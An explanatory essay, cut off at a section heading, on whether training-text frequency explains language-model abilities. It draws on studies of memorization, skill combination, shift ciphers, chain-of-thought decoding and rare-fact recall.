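# Do Training-Text Frequencies Explain What Language Models Can and Cannot Do?

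## What it means to say that a language model mirrors its training text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

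Language models owe most of their knowledge to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. Many people conclude that a model mirrors this text, performing well where it contains many examples and badly where it contains few. The frequency explanation is the precise version of this idea: a model succeeds or fails on a task according to how common the task, the question or the answer is in its training text. People use this claim both to explain particular mistakes and to predict what models will never manage, but it could explain mistakes well and still be bad at prediction.

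### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each candidate for the next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that fix its behavior, so that the right token would have had a higher probability. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, write the penalty for a whole text as a sum:

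loss = −Σ log P(next word | all the words before it)

A model that gave the right word a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on that word. At a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6.

A model can lower its loss considerably by counting phrases. A tally is enough to predict "America" after "the United States of". Arora and Goyal use a harder example, which Terry Winograd published in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar lets "they" refer to either party, but a human reader has no doubt that the councilmen feared violence. A model that gives the two readings equal probability incurs a loss of log 2 where the reader would incur none, and it incurs more loss at other ambiguous pronouns throughout ordinary English. Training therefore pushes the network toward getting such cases right, but the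 argument doesn't establish whether it does so by copying or by some other means.

The largest training sets contain tens of trillions of words, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. With so much text, a model often sees each passage only once or a few times. Arora and Goyal point out that by the end of training, the model's loss on fresh text of the same kind is almost the same as its loss on the training text. If the model merely stored passages, its loss would be far lower on the training text.

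A base model has had only pretraining, while the models people talk to have had further training. DeepSeek, for instance, trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields on selected examples. It then applied reinforcement learning to them, in which a model's own attempts are scored and the higher-scoring ones become more likely, and merged the specialists into one model. "Training text" therefore includes a good deal that nobody put on the web.

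### The parrot and four claims about ability

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known statement of the mirror idea in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine and no reference to meaning. They called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning governed by chance. They argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, while training text has only the forms, and that readers supply any coherence they find in the output. Emily Bender, a linguist, said in a University of Washington article about the paper that text generated this way "has no communicative intent."

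Bender and colleagues' description of language models as "stochastic parrots" is a claim about meaning, and it is compatible with any test score. They accepted that a large model might handle linguistic form well enough to pass tests of understanding, but objected to calling the result understanding. Others have treated the description as a claim about ability. Arora and Goyal, for instance, take the "stochastic parrots" view to be that every learned behavior was already present somewhere in the training corpus. At least four claims about ability now share the name, and evidence against one often does not refute the others.

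The crudest reading is lookup, in which the model stores text and returns the stored piece that fits. Except by luck, such a model could answer a question only if the answer or a near copy of it was in the training text.

A milder claim is that a model's answers are biased toward common text. The model may well be working something out, but when the right answer is an unusual string of words and a similar string is more familiar, it tends to produce the familiar one. The bias depends on output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. If the claim is right, models will be less accurate when the answer is unusual than when it is common, even if both take the same work. The claim doesn't imply any upper limit on ability.

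The argument that mirroring limits what a model can do depends on a claim about task frequency, meaning how often the training text shows a kind of task. The claim is that a model can do only what the text often demonstrates, so it should do badly at rare kinds of task and fail completely at kinds that nobody has written down. Forecasts that models will never do some particular thing tend to rest on this claim, whether or not the forecaster states it.

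A critic can also reply that whatever the model did was in the data somewhere. No person has read tens of trillions of words, so the critic can always suppose a source, and no possible result could count against this reply. It becomes testable once the critic names the data, such as a particular web page, a textbook or a searchable corpus, because others can then check it.

### What counts as stored text

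Language models memorize some of their training text. Memorization is the storage of particular training items, so that success depends on having seen the item or a near copy. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model assembles a passage from several overlapping versions. A search for exact duplicates would miss this kind of memorization.

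Word-for-word output is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model completes with "John Doe". The whole sentence may be in the training text, yet John Doe is a stock placeholder name and would be a fair guess without it. They separate the possibilities with Bayes' rule. For an opening p and a continuation s,

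P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The left side can be high because s is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large and reflects the pull toward common text. It can also be high because s goes with this opening in particular, which makes the ratio P(p | s) / P(p) large and indicates lookup. Tiwari and colleagues call a sequence memorized only if the model is likely to produce it and the ratio is also large. They tested sequences from the training text of Llama and OPT, two families of open models. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the older word-for-word test failed the new one. A more direct method compares a model trained with the sequence to one trained without it. This takes far too much computation for large models, but on 50 sequences in small models, its scores correlated fairly well with those of the new test (0.71).

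### Counting

A weakness of lookup is that there is too little training text, which we can see without examining a model's internals. For example, there are 9 × 10^11 12-digit numbers, and so about 8 × 10^23 ordered pairs of them to add. DeepSeek's larger training set has 3.3 × 10^13 tokens. Even if every token were a complete worked sum, the text would cover only one pair in 25 billion, and a set of 10^14 tokens would cover one in 8 billion. The model could not store the full table either, since the larger DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, or one for every 500 billion pairs.

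A model that correctly adds randomly drawn 12-digit pairs without a calculator is not looking up whole sums, because there are too many possible pairs to store, but it could still be looking up parts of them. The school method needs only a table of 200 entries (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry) and a rule for moving from column to column. Together these form a procedure that works equally well on pairs nobody has ever written down. We can't tell from the number of possible pairs whether the model uses this method or a messier set of shortcuts that happens to work on most pairs.

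Arora and Goyal apply the same arithmetic to language. Suppose that understanding a passage takes several basic skills at once, such as following a metaphor and resolving a pronoun. The number of combinations of k skills grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of skills, so there are soon more combinations than any corpus can contain. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must therefore handle some that were absent from its training text. Arora and Goyal also use the regular fall in loss as models grow to derive that competence at combinations should improve almost as fast as competence at single skills. The derivation requires strong assumptions, including that texts combine skills at random.

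Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this argument in *Skill-Mix*. They collected 101 language skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 uncommon topics, then asked models to write a few sentences on a random topic that show k random skills. For example, they requested three sentences about dueling that contain self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. A list of 1,000 skills would give over 10^12 sets of five. When the researchers took the four-skill test themselves, they needed more than seven minutes per question. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, earned full marks on 36% of the five-skill combinations in at least one of three attempts, compared with 4% for GPT-3.5.

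The share of those combinations that were new to GPT-4 can be estimated from how often skills and topics appear in text. A corpus of L sentences should contain a given combination of k skills and a topic about p_s^k × p_t × L times, where p_s is the fraction of sentences containing the average skill and p_t is the fraction containing the average topic. Yu and colleagues dropped the 17 most common skills and estimated these quantities from RedPajama, an open corpus. They got at most 0.07 occurrences per combination for five skills and 0.001 for six, so the corpus should contain no more than 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. Under the strictest grading, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% and 8% respectively. At least 5 of every 12 successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, were therefore on new combinations.

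The five-skill result depends heavily on the assumed size of GPT-4's training text. OpenAI has not released that text, but Epoch AI lists its size as 4.9 trillion words or tokens. Yu and colleagues assume 50 billion sentences, which at 20 words each is about a fifth of that. Using the larger size multiplies the five-skill limit of 0.07 by five, which puts it well above GPT-4's score. The six-skill limit rises only to 0.005, so the conclusion still holds there by a wide margin. Other weaknesses are that the formula treats skills as independent, which the researchers checked only for pairs, and that GPT-4 itself graded the answers, with people checking samples.

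Later work controls part of the training. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) took a small open model that was bad at two of the Skill-Mix skills, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. It taught the model each skill from 300 examples that excluded the other skill, and tied each skill to its own new token. The model then produced texts with both skills at high accuracy. Its pretraining text may have contained the two skills together, but the examples that led to the improvement did not.

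### Block's machine

Philosophers had considered the lookup idea decades before. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list in advance every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one party talks sense. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour ends. The machine would pass any conversation test of that length, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster." Any good pun it made would be one that a programmer had already thought of.

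Behavior alone cannot exclude lookup in principle, because for any finite set of questions there is a possible table that contains all the right answers, and from outside it would look the same as a thinker. Block was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. He noted himself how large the table would be. By a rough count, an hour's conversation allows 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted again under tighter rules and got more than 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn of the conversation.

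Block thought that programmers might find tricks to shrink the table. McDermott replied that a table with enough such tricks to fit in the universe would be a program that keeps track of who said what and on which topic. Suppose the questioner says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall the name. A true table needs a separate branch for every name that anyone might give, while a program with a storage slot for the name, which is ordinary programming, needs only one. A language model has to fit in at most a few trillion numbers, so it is not looking up its replies in Block's table when it talks for an hour about new things.

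McDermott and Ben-Yami criticize the toaster verdict, but their objections don't affect the count. McDermott argues that the table might be an optimized version of an intelligent program and as intelligent as the original. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's conversation, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

### General computation

Ruling out the table doesn't establish what a model does instead. The usual word for the alternative is "reasoning", which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from each other. The article reports that researchers disagree about whether models do this. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University prefers the term "approximate retrieval". Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University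 and Google, told the magazine that the goal is a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it.

General computation is a procedure that works equally well on common and rare instances that take the same number of steps. A tester can look for it by comparing a model's accuracy on common and rare problems that need the same steps. No gap in accuracy means general computation, which is the working sense of "reasoning" here, and a wide gap favors the frequency explanation. Many results will fall in between, so the size of the gap matters more than whether there is one.

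General computation can still make mistakes. A procedure that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. It fails more often on longer problems, but among problems of the same length, it fails as often on those that are common in the training text as on those that are rare.

Errors can also lean toward common text without marking the limit of what a model can do, just as people who write last year's date in early January know what year it is. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, and the wrong one is a thousand times more common as text. By Bayes' rule, if the model's work on the problem favors the right answer by only ten to one, the wrong answer wins by a hundred to one. If the work favors the right answer by a million to one, the right answer wins by a thousand to one. The bias toward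 common text is the same in both cases, but it decides the outcome only when the model's work is too weak to outweigh it. A better model can therefore keep the old bias and avoid most of the old errors, and even a complete list of those errors would not have predicted this improvement.

When Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills from Skill-Mix, GPT-4's score fell from 24% to 12% on combinations of five skills and from 19% to 8% on combinations of six, but it did not fall on combinations of two, three or four. So common skills helped GPT-4 when the task was hard. Yet nearly all of its remaining six-skill successes were on combinations that were almost certainly not in the training text.

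### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A model's better performance on common problems than on rare ones supports the frequency explanation only if the problems are otherwise alike, and they seldom are. Most often, they also differ in the number of steps they need. Products of 12-digit numbers are rarer in text than products of two-digit numbers, but the school method also needs 144 single-digit multiplications for the longer products and only four for the shorter ones. Both the frequency explanation and the number of steps therefore predict that a model will fail on the longer products.

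Some tasks are rare because they are hard for anyone. Few people write three sentences on dueling that use four rhetorical devices, and the researchers who tried were slow at it. If people also do worse on the rare version of a task, its rarity in the training text may have nothing to do with the model's trouble. A tester needs human scores on the same problems, or pairs of problems shown to be equally hard.

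Splitting text into tokens causes errors that look like failures of reasoning. Models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", even though the word is common and the question is easy. The word may reach the model as pieces such as "straw" and "berry", each a single unit with no visible letters, so the model has to have learned the spelling of each piece separately. The usual methods of splitting text also give common words few tokens and rare words many. A rare word is therefore a longer input as well as a less familiar one, and a test that doesn't account for length will attribute the whole difference in performance to frequency.

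Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training text, usually has the opposite effect, making a model that memorizes look like one that computes. Companies rarely release their training text, so outsiders can seldom check for it. Yu and colleagues found indirect signs of it. Falcon-180B-Chat and Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular public leaderboard but below it on Skill-Mix, where each question is a fresh random draw. The researchers suspected that developers had trained on material close to the leaderboard's questions. Fresh random problems are the best protection against contamination, but they do not control for steps, difficulty or tokens. Controlling for those requires a task in which one rule, applied the same number of times to inputs of the same length, sometimes produces ordinary text and sometimes strange text. Simple ciphers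 come close to meeting this requirement.

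## Ciphers and word-reordering tasks

A shift cipher replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" To decode the message, the reader moves each letter back by the same number of places. This rule works for every message and every shift, so a person who can decode one message can decode them all. But people use some shifts much more often than others. Internet forum members use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide puzzle hints and spoilers. Tutorial writers favor a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it, while almost nobody has a reason to use a shift of 2.

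McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave the most developed version of the frequency explanation and tested it on eleven tasks, most of them about as simple as this one. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. They argued that training a model to do this influences everything it does, even in tasks where probability has no bearing on the right answer. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, and more accurate on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They expected the question's probability to matter too, but less. A model that applied the decoding rule reliably would show none of these differences.

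### Why a likely answer should help

A model answers a question by searching for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the candidate with the largest P(input | output) × P(output), since P(input) is the same for every candidate. The first factor measures how well the candidate fits the question, and the second is output probability. Only one message fits a given cipher text, so a perfect decoder would give every other message a first factor of zero, and output probability could never change the result. But trained networks almost never assign a probability of exactly zero. They give near misses a small first factor, so the model may choose a near miss if its output probability is much higher than the correct message's.

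One of the test sentences was written in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet. Its last word, "bjy", decodes to "owl", and the whole sentence reads "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 answered "own", which would have been "bja" in rot-13.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose that "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" to end this sentence, and that the model misreads one letter in a hundred, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other 25 letters. A final y is then 0.99/0.0004, or about 2,500, times as likely if the word is "owl" as if it is "own". Taking both ratios into account, "own" is still four times as likely as "owl". If the model misreads only one letter in a thousand, the second ratio rises to about 25,000, and "owl" becomes 2.5 times as likely as "own". McCoy and colleagues expect a network trained to predict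 text to behave roughly as if it carried out this calculation, without assuming that it does.

The probability of the input drops out of the comparison, so it can matter only indirectly, when a task requires knowledge about a particular input that the model can learn only by seeing that input in training. For instance, a model may handle the enciphered form of "time" better than that of "emit" because it has seen the first more often. Output probability matters in these cases too, and whenever the model is at all uncertain about the answer, which is most of the time.

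### The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

To vary output probability, McCoy and colleagues made three sets of sentences. The first contained 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they used a smaller language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Each new word had the same number of letters and tokens as the one it replaced. For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set, leaving the first and last in place, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Decoding therefore requires shifting the same number of letters in all three sets, and the enciphered versions are about equally improbable as inputs.

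To check whether tokenization kept the models from spelling words, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%. An inability to spell therefore doesn't explain the models' difficulty with these tasks, although spelling a word on request is probably easier than using its letters in the middle of another task.

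GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. The same pattern appeared when it had to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, translate from Pig Latin, or swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) highlights a stark result from the counting task, in which GPT-4 correctly counted lists of 30 letters 97% of the time but lists of 29 only 17% of the time. Counting to 29 takes one fewer step, but people write the number 30 more often. Some of the 97% is presumably luck, since a model biased toward round numbers will be right whenever the answer is round.

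| GPT-4's task | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (ordinary sentences) | 13% (shuffled words) |
| Reverse the order of words | 97% (ordinary sentences) | 53% (shuffled words) |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% (ordinary sentences) | 28% (shuffled words) |
| Swap articles | 83% (ordinary sentences) | 2% (shuffled words) |
| Count letters | 97% (answer is 30) | 17% (answer is 29) |
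| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (commonest variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Join letters of several words | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |

GPT-4's wrong answers also fit the theory. The "owl" sentence comes from another test, in which the researchers replaced one word of each ordinary sentence with an odd one. GPT-4 wrote the expected word more often than the correct one, for example changing "collaborate with otters" to "collaborate with others". When it decoded a shift of 10, which it could hardly do, it sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the message, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. If a model can barely distinguish which message fits the cipher, the first factor is nearly the same for every candidate, so its answer depends almost entirely on output probability.

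The evidence on task frequency is strongest for the ciphers. In C4, a public collection of web text, the three most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. With each of the other 22 shifts it decoded less than 3%. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2, which doesn't seem harder than shifts of 1, 3 and 13 by any obvious measure.

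The order of the top three does not fit as well. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain more tutorials and fewer forum posts than C4 does, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

Pig Latin speakers move the consonants at the start of a word to the end and add "ay". When a word begins with a vowel, some speakers add "way" and others add "ay", "yay" or "hay". GPT-4 translated more accurately into the variants that appear more often in a sample of web text, even though most words are the same in all four.

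A few of the other pairs may differ in difficulty as well as frequency. People recite the alphabet forward, so they too would probably be slower at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order, and the second letter of a word may be harder to pick out than the first. McCoy and colleagues partly address this concern with a number-sorting task. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so working backward is not difficult in itself.

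Rot-13 also lets us compare the effect of the answer's probability with that of the question's. Shifting by 13 twice goes once round the alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, except that the ordinary English is in the question when encoding and in the answer when decoding. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21% of them correctly. Its encoding score fell to 11% on the shuffled sentences, a much smaller drop than in decoding. The question's probability had no significant effect on GPT-4's scores in word reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms.

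McCoy and colleagues make predictions of the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y", and they explicitly do not claim that models cannot do X. They put most of their questions plainly, without encouraging the model to work step by step, because a comparison only requires the same treatment on both sides. Showing that GPT-4 could not decode a shift of 2 would have required trying every reasonable way of asking. The Bayes argument doesn't support a permanent limit either, since in the owl example fewer misread letters were enough to reverse the result.

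### Letting the model write out its steps

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its final answer. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied how it affects performance on shift ciphers. They used all 25 shifts to encipher seven-letter strings, each two tokens long. The strings ranged from words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4's accuracy was zero at most shifts when it had to answer immediately, but averaged 32% when the prompt showed it how to decode one letter at a time.

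Both frequency effects persisted. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, where GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely strings and 26% of the least likely. But frequency cannot explain why accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again from 20 to 25. A shift of 25 is rare in web text, but a model can undo it by moving each letter one step forward instead of 25 steps back. A shift of k takes the smaller of k and 26 − k steps to undo, and GPT-4 made more mistakes as this number grew. A general procedure with a small chance of error at each step would produce the same pattern. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

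The written steps also show where the preference for likely answers enters. If a model decodes the letters S, T, A and Z, its final answer should be STAZ, but it may write STAY. Prabhakar and colleagues found that, at a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly in 16 out of 100 cases for both common words and nonsense strings. Its final answer was correct in 70 cases for common words but only 26 for nonsense strings, so the whole gap of 44 points arose when GPT-4 put its answer together. With common words, it gave the right answer 55 times after getting at least one letter wrong. Prabhakar and colleagues think that for this familiar shift GPT-4 could also go straight from the cipher text to the word, which gave it a second way to reach the answer.

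A numerical version of the task supports this reading. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at shifting a sequence of numbers by a fixed amount, which takes the same steps as decoding letters, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. Part of the improvement must come from not having to recall each letter's position in the alphabet. The lack of a familiar wrong answer may also help, since few number sequences resemble a well-known one the way STAZ resembles STAY.

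OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes a long chain of thought before every answer, a skill OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It decoded 92% of the ciphers with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely, so its worst result was almost as good as GPT-4's best. The gap of 45 points was no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38. We would expect these results if o1 had become much better at decoding but still favored familiar text.

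On the original tests, the gap between common and rare task variants almost disappeared with o1. For acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores that close to the maximum can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with the letter i, it did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. On shift ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but it did better with 13, the more common shift, when the answer was unlikely text.

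On all four tasks in which the researchers varied output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens in its hidden chain of thought when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for the rare cipher and for second-letter acronyms than for their common counterparts, although its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were almost identical. A fully general procedure would not need extra tokens for the rare cipher. Still, o1 did far better on the rare tasks than GPT-4, getting 99.9% right compared with 3%.

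### Later cipher tests

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found both effects in GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4. With a shift of 3, it decoded all of the real-word texts and 28% of the nonsense-word texts. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% and 32%. GPT-4o did better with the familiar shift only on real words, which led Musawi and Lu to suspect that it had memorized the enciphered forms of particular words. Each score rests on only 25 texts. Nonsense words also usually split into more tokens than real ones. Prabhakar and colleagues controlled for this difference, but Musawi and Lu do not report doing so.

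GPT-4o made errors when it applied the decoding rule itself, but it could also write a short program to do the decoding. Musawi and Lu ran these programs, and every one gave the right answer for every shift and both kinds of text. They take this as a sign that GPT-4o had memorized the code. Perhaps it had, but the program is a general procedure either way, and a model that can run its own code would have no reason to do worse on nonsense.

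Their brief trials of reasoning models, which developers train further to write chains of thought, show that output probability also affects the chain itself. QwQ-32B, an open model, often decoded a nonsense text, rejected the result because it did not look like English, and ran out of tokens before settling on an answer. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought contained similar doubts about the one nonsense text that Musawi and Lu gave it to decode, but it eventually decoded the text correctly. It then failed to encode the same text, "rakibo zlmqwe", in all five attempts. Most of these attempts swapped two neighboring letters.

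*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which a model works out written instructions for a task from examples. On shift ciphers, these instructions raised accuracy more for uncommon shifts than for common ones, possibly because they spelled out what to do at the end of the alphabet. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its lowest setting. However, GPT-4o got worse at a shift of 10. The models that Musawi and Lu tested and those that improved in *Strategy-Induct* date from 2024 and early 2025, so it is unclear from these results how much of the effect remains in the models of late 2026.

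### Rare words in ordinary questions

Few people need a language model to decode nonsense. The frequency explanation would matter much more if a model failed at ordinary questions because the questioner chose unusual words. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tested this with 738 school mathematics problems, each in a common and a rare wording. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce twenty paraphrases of every problem and picked the two with the highest and lowest frequency, which they defined as the geometric mean of the frequencies of the words:

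sentence frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

Here f₁ to f_K are the frequencies of the K words. Three human annotators had to agree that the paraphrases meant the same as the original. Every model did better with the common wording. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems when they were phrased in common words and 63.6% when they were phrased in rare words. The gap was also about eight points for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B.

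Eight points probably overstates the effect of frequency alone. The rare paraphrases were meant to use "less common, more complex" words, so they may simply be harder for both people and models to read. The frequencies also come from general word lists, not the models' training text.

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, controlled difficulty more tightly. They started from an established grammar test that pairs nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. They rebuilt all 67 types of sentence pair with common, rare and very rare words. A typical very rare word is about 160 times less frequent than a typical common one. As the words became rarer, the models gave the sentences steadily lower probabilities. But accuracy across seven base models, which was between 76% and 79% with common words, fell by only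 0.6 to 2.6 points with very rare ones.

The Bayes argument accounts for this. A rare word lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair by about the same factor, so the factor cancels in the comparison. In the ciphers, however, the correct answer was unlikely and a wrong alternative was common. Rare text is therefore a problem mainly when a similar but more common text is a possible answer.

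The losses that White and Arase did find were mostly in sentences that depend on knowing a particular word. A model can tell that "these" needs a plural noun without knowing much about the noun. But it has to know how "laud" and "toil" behave to tell that "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" is acceptable and "All fitters are toiled by most laymen" is not. McCoy and colleagues had expected input probability to matter in this kind of case.

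### What a model tends to say and what it can say

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behavior observed on a given occasion. Ku and colleagues recommend the same distinction for language models. Counts of a model's answers measure performance, and a model may rarely give an answer even when it is able to find it.

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, measured how much more often models give some correct answers than others. "Frequency" here refers to the model's answers, not to counts of training text. In their puzzles, five items must each receive a different one of five values, and clues such as "E1 is not in V2" leave two, four or six correct solutions. They told the models that any correct solution would do and asked them to solve each puzzle 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, the solution a model gave most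 often accounted for 58% to 72% of its correct answers. Choosing evenly at random would have put that share at about 26%. The solution that came last in an item-by-item search made up 4% to 10% of the answers.

Hou and Tang then added facts that ruled out all but one solution. The models produced that solution 95% to 100% of the time on average, whether or not they had favored it before. The success rate was lower on logic puzzles in everyday language, between 77% and 100%, but the models found neglected solutions about as reliably as favored ones. A low count is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot find a solution. But the added facts also make a puzzle easier, so the experiment does not show that a model had considered the neglected solutions when it first answered.

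A model's favorite answer also doesn't have to be the one most familiar from training. Hou and Tang could often predict the favorite from a simple search rule: begin with the item that has the fewest options left, try the values in the order in which the prompt lists them, and stop at the first complete solution. They then fixed their predictions in advance and tested the rule on new puzzles. Where it predicted a different answer from a search through the items in name order, the models' answers matched the rule more often, by 26 to 40 percentage points. In another test, they replaced the values with arbitrary words and reversed the order of the list, and the share of answers that matched the newly predicted solution rose by 42 to 49 points. The models may well have learned from training text to work through a list from the top, but the frequency of the particular answers can't explain why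 the favorite changed with the order of the list.

Added facts help because the puzzle already contains everything needed to solve it. That isn't true of one of the eleven tasks in *Embers of Autoregression*, which asked for the birthdays of public figures. GPT-4 was right about 99% of the people whose names appear most often in web text and 23% of those whose names appear least often. A model can't work out a date of birth from a name, so without access to outside sources it has to have stored the date to answer correctly.

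## Recall of common and rare facts

The frequency explanation should work best for facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot compute from general rules. If a person's birthday is not in the training text, the model can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Accuracy should therefore rise from almost nothing as a fact becomes more common in the training text. GPT-4's scores on birthdays fit this prediction, but McCoy and colleagues had to count names in other web text instead of GPT-4's own training text. A better test requires a model whose training text anyone can search.

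### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested several open models on quiz questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when about 10 documents matched and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The count is only a rough measure of how often the text states the fact, because only a third of the matching documents in a sample of 300 that the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question.

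Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder for reasons other than rarity. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, and so did GPT-Neo, another family of open models, when the researchers put the paragraph containing the answer in the prompt.

The researchers then tested the effect of removing documents from the training text. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that matched those questions, and trained a second model on the remaining 70% of the text. The second model did clearly worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. The first model already did badly on questions with few matches, so accuracy on those could not drop much. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for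 some of the drop, but the experiment is still good evidence that matching documents cause higher accuracy.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. By extending that line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, though the paper's introduction gives 10^15. Even the lower figure is about 600 times the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

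Newer models have nevertheless stored most rare facts, at least those in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the article. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer several questions about it without the passage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. When it had to answer at once, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

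Chain-of-thought reasoning narrowed this gap from 21 points to 12.5, although each question takes only one step. Rarity now seems to affect whether a model can retrieve a fact much more than whether it has stored the fact. However, page views are only a stand-in for counts of training documents. The leading passage may also let a model guess some facts it hasn't stored, though the researchers tried to leave out facts that are easy to guess.

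### Why facts seen once set a floor

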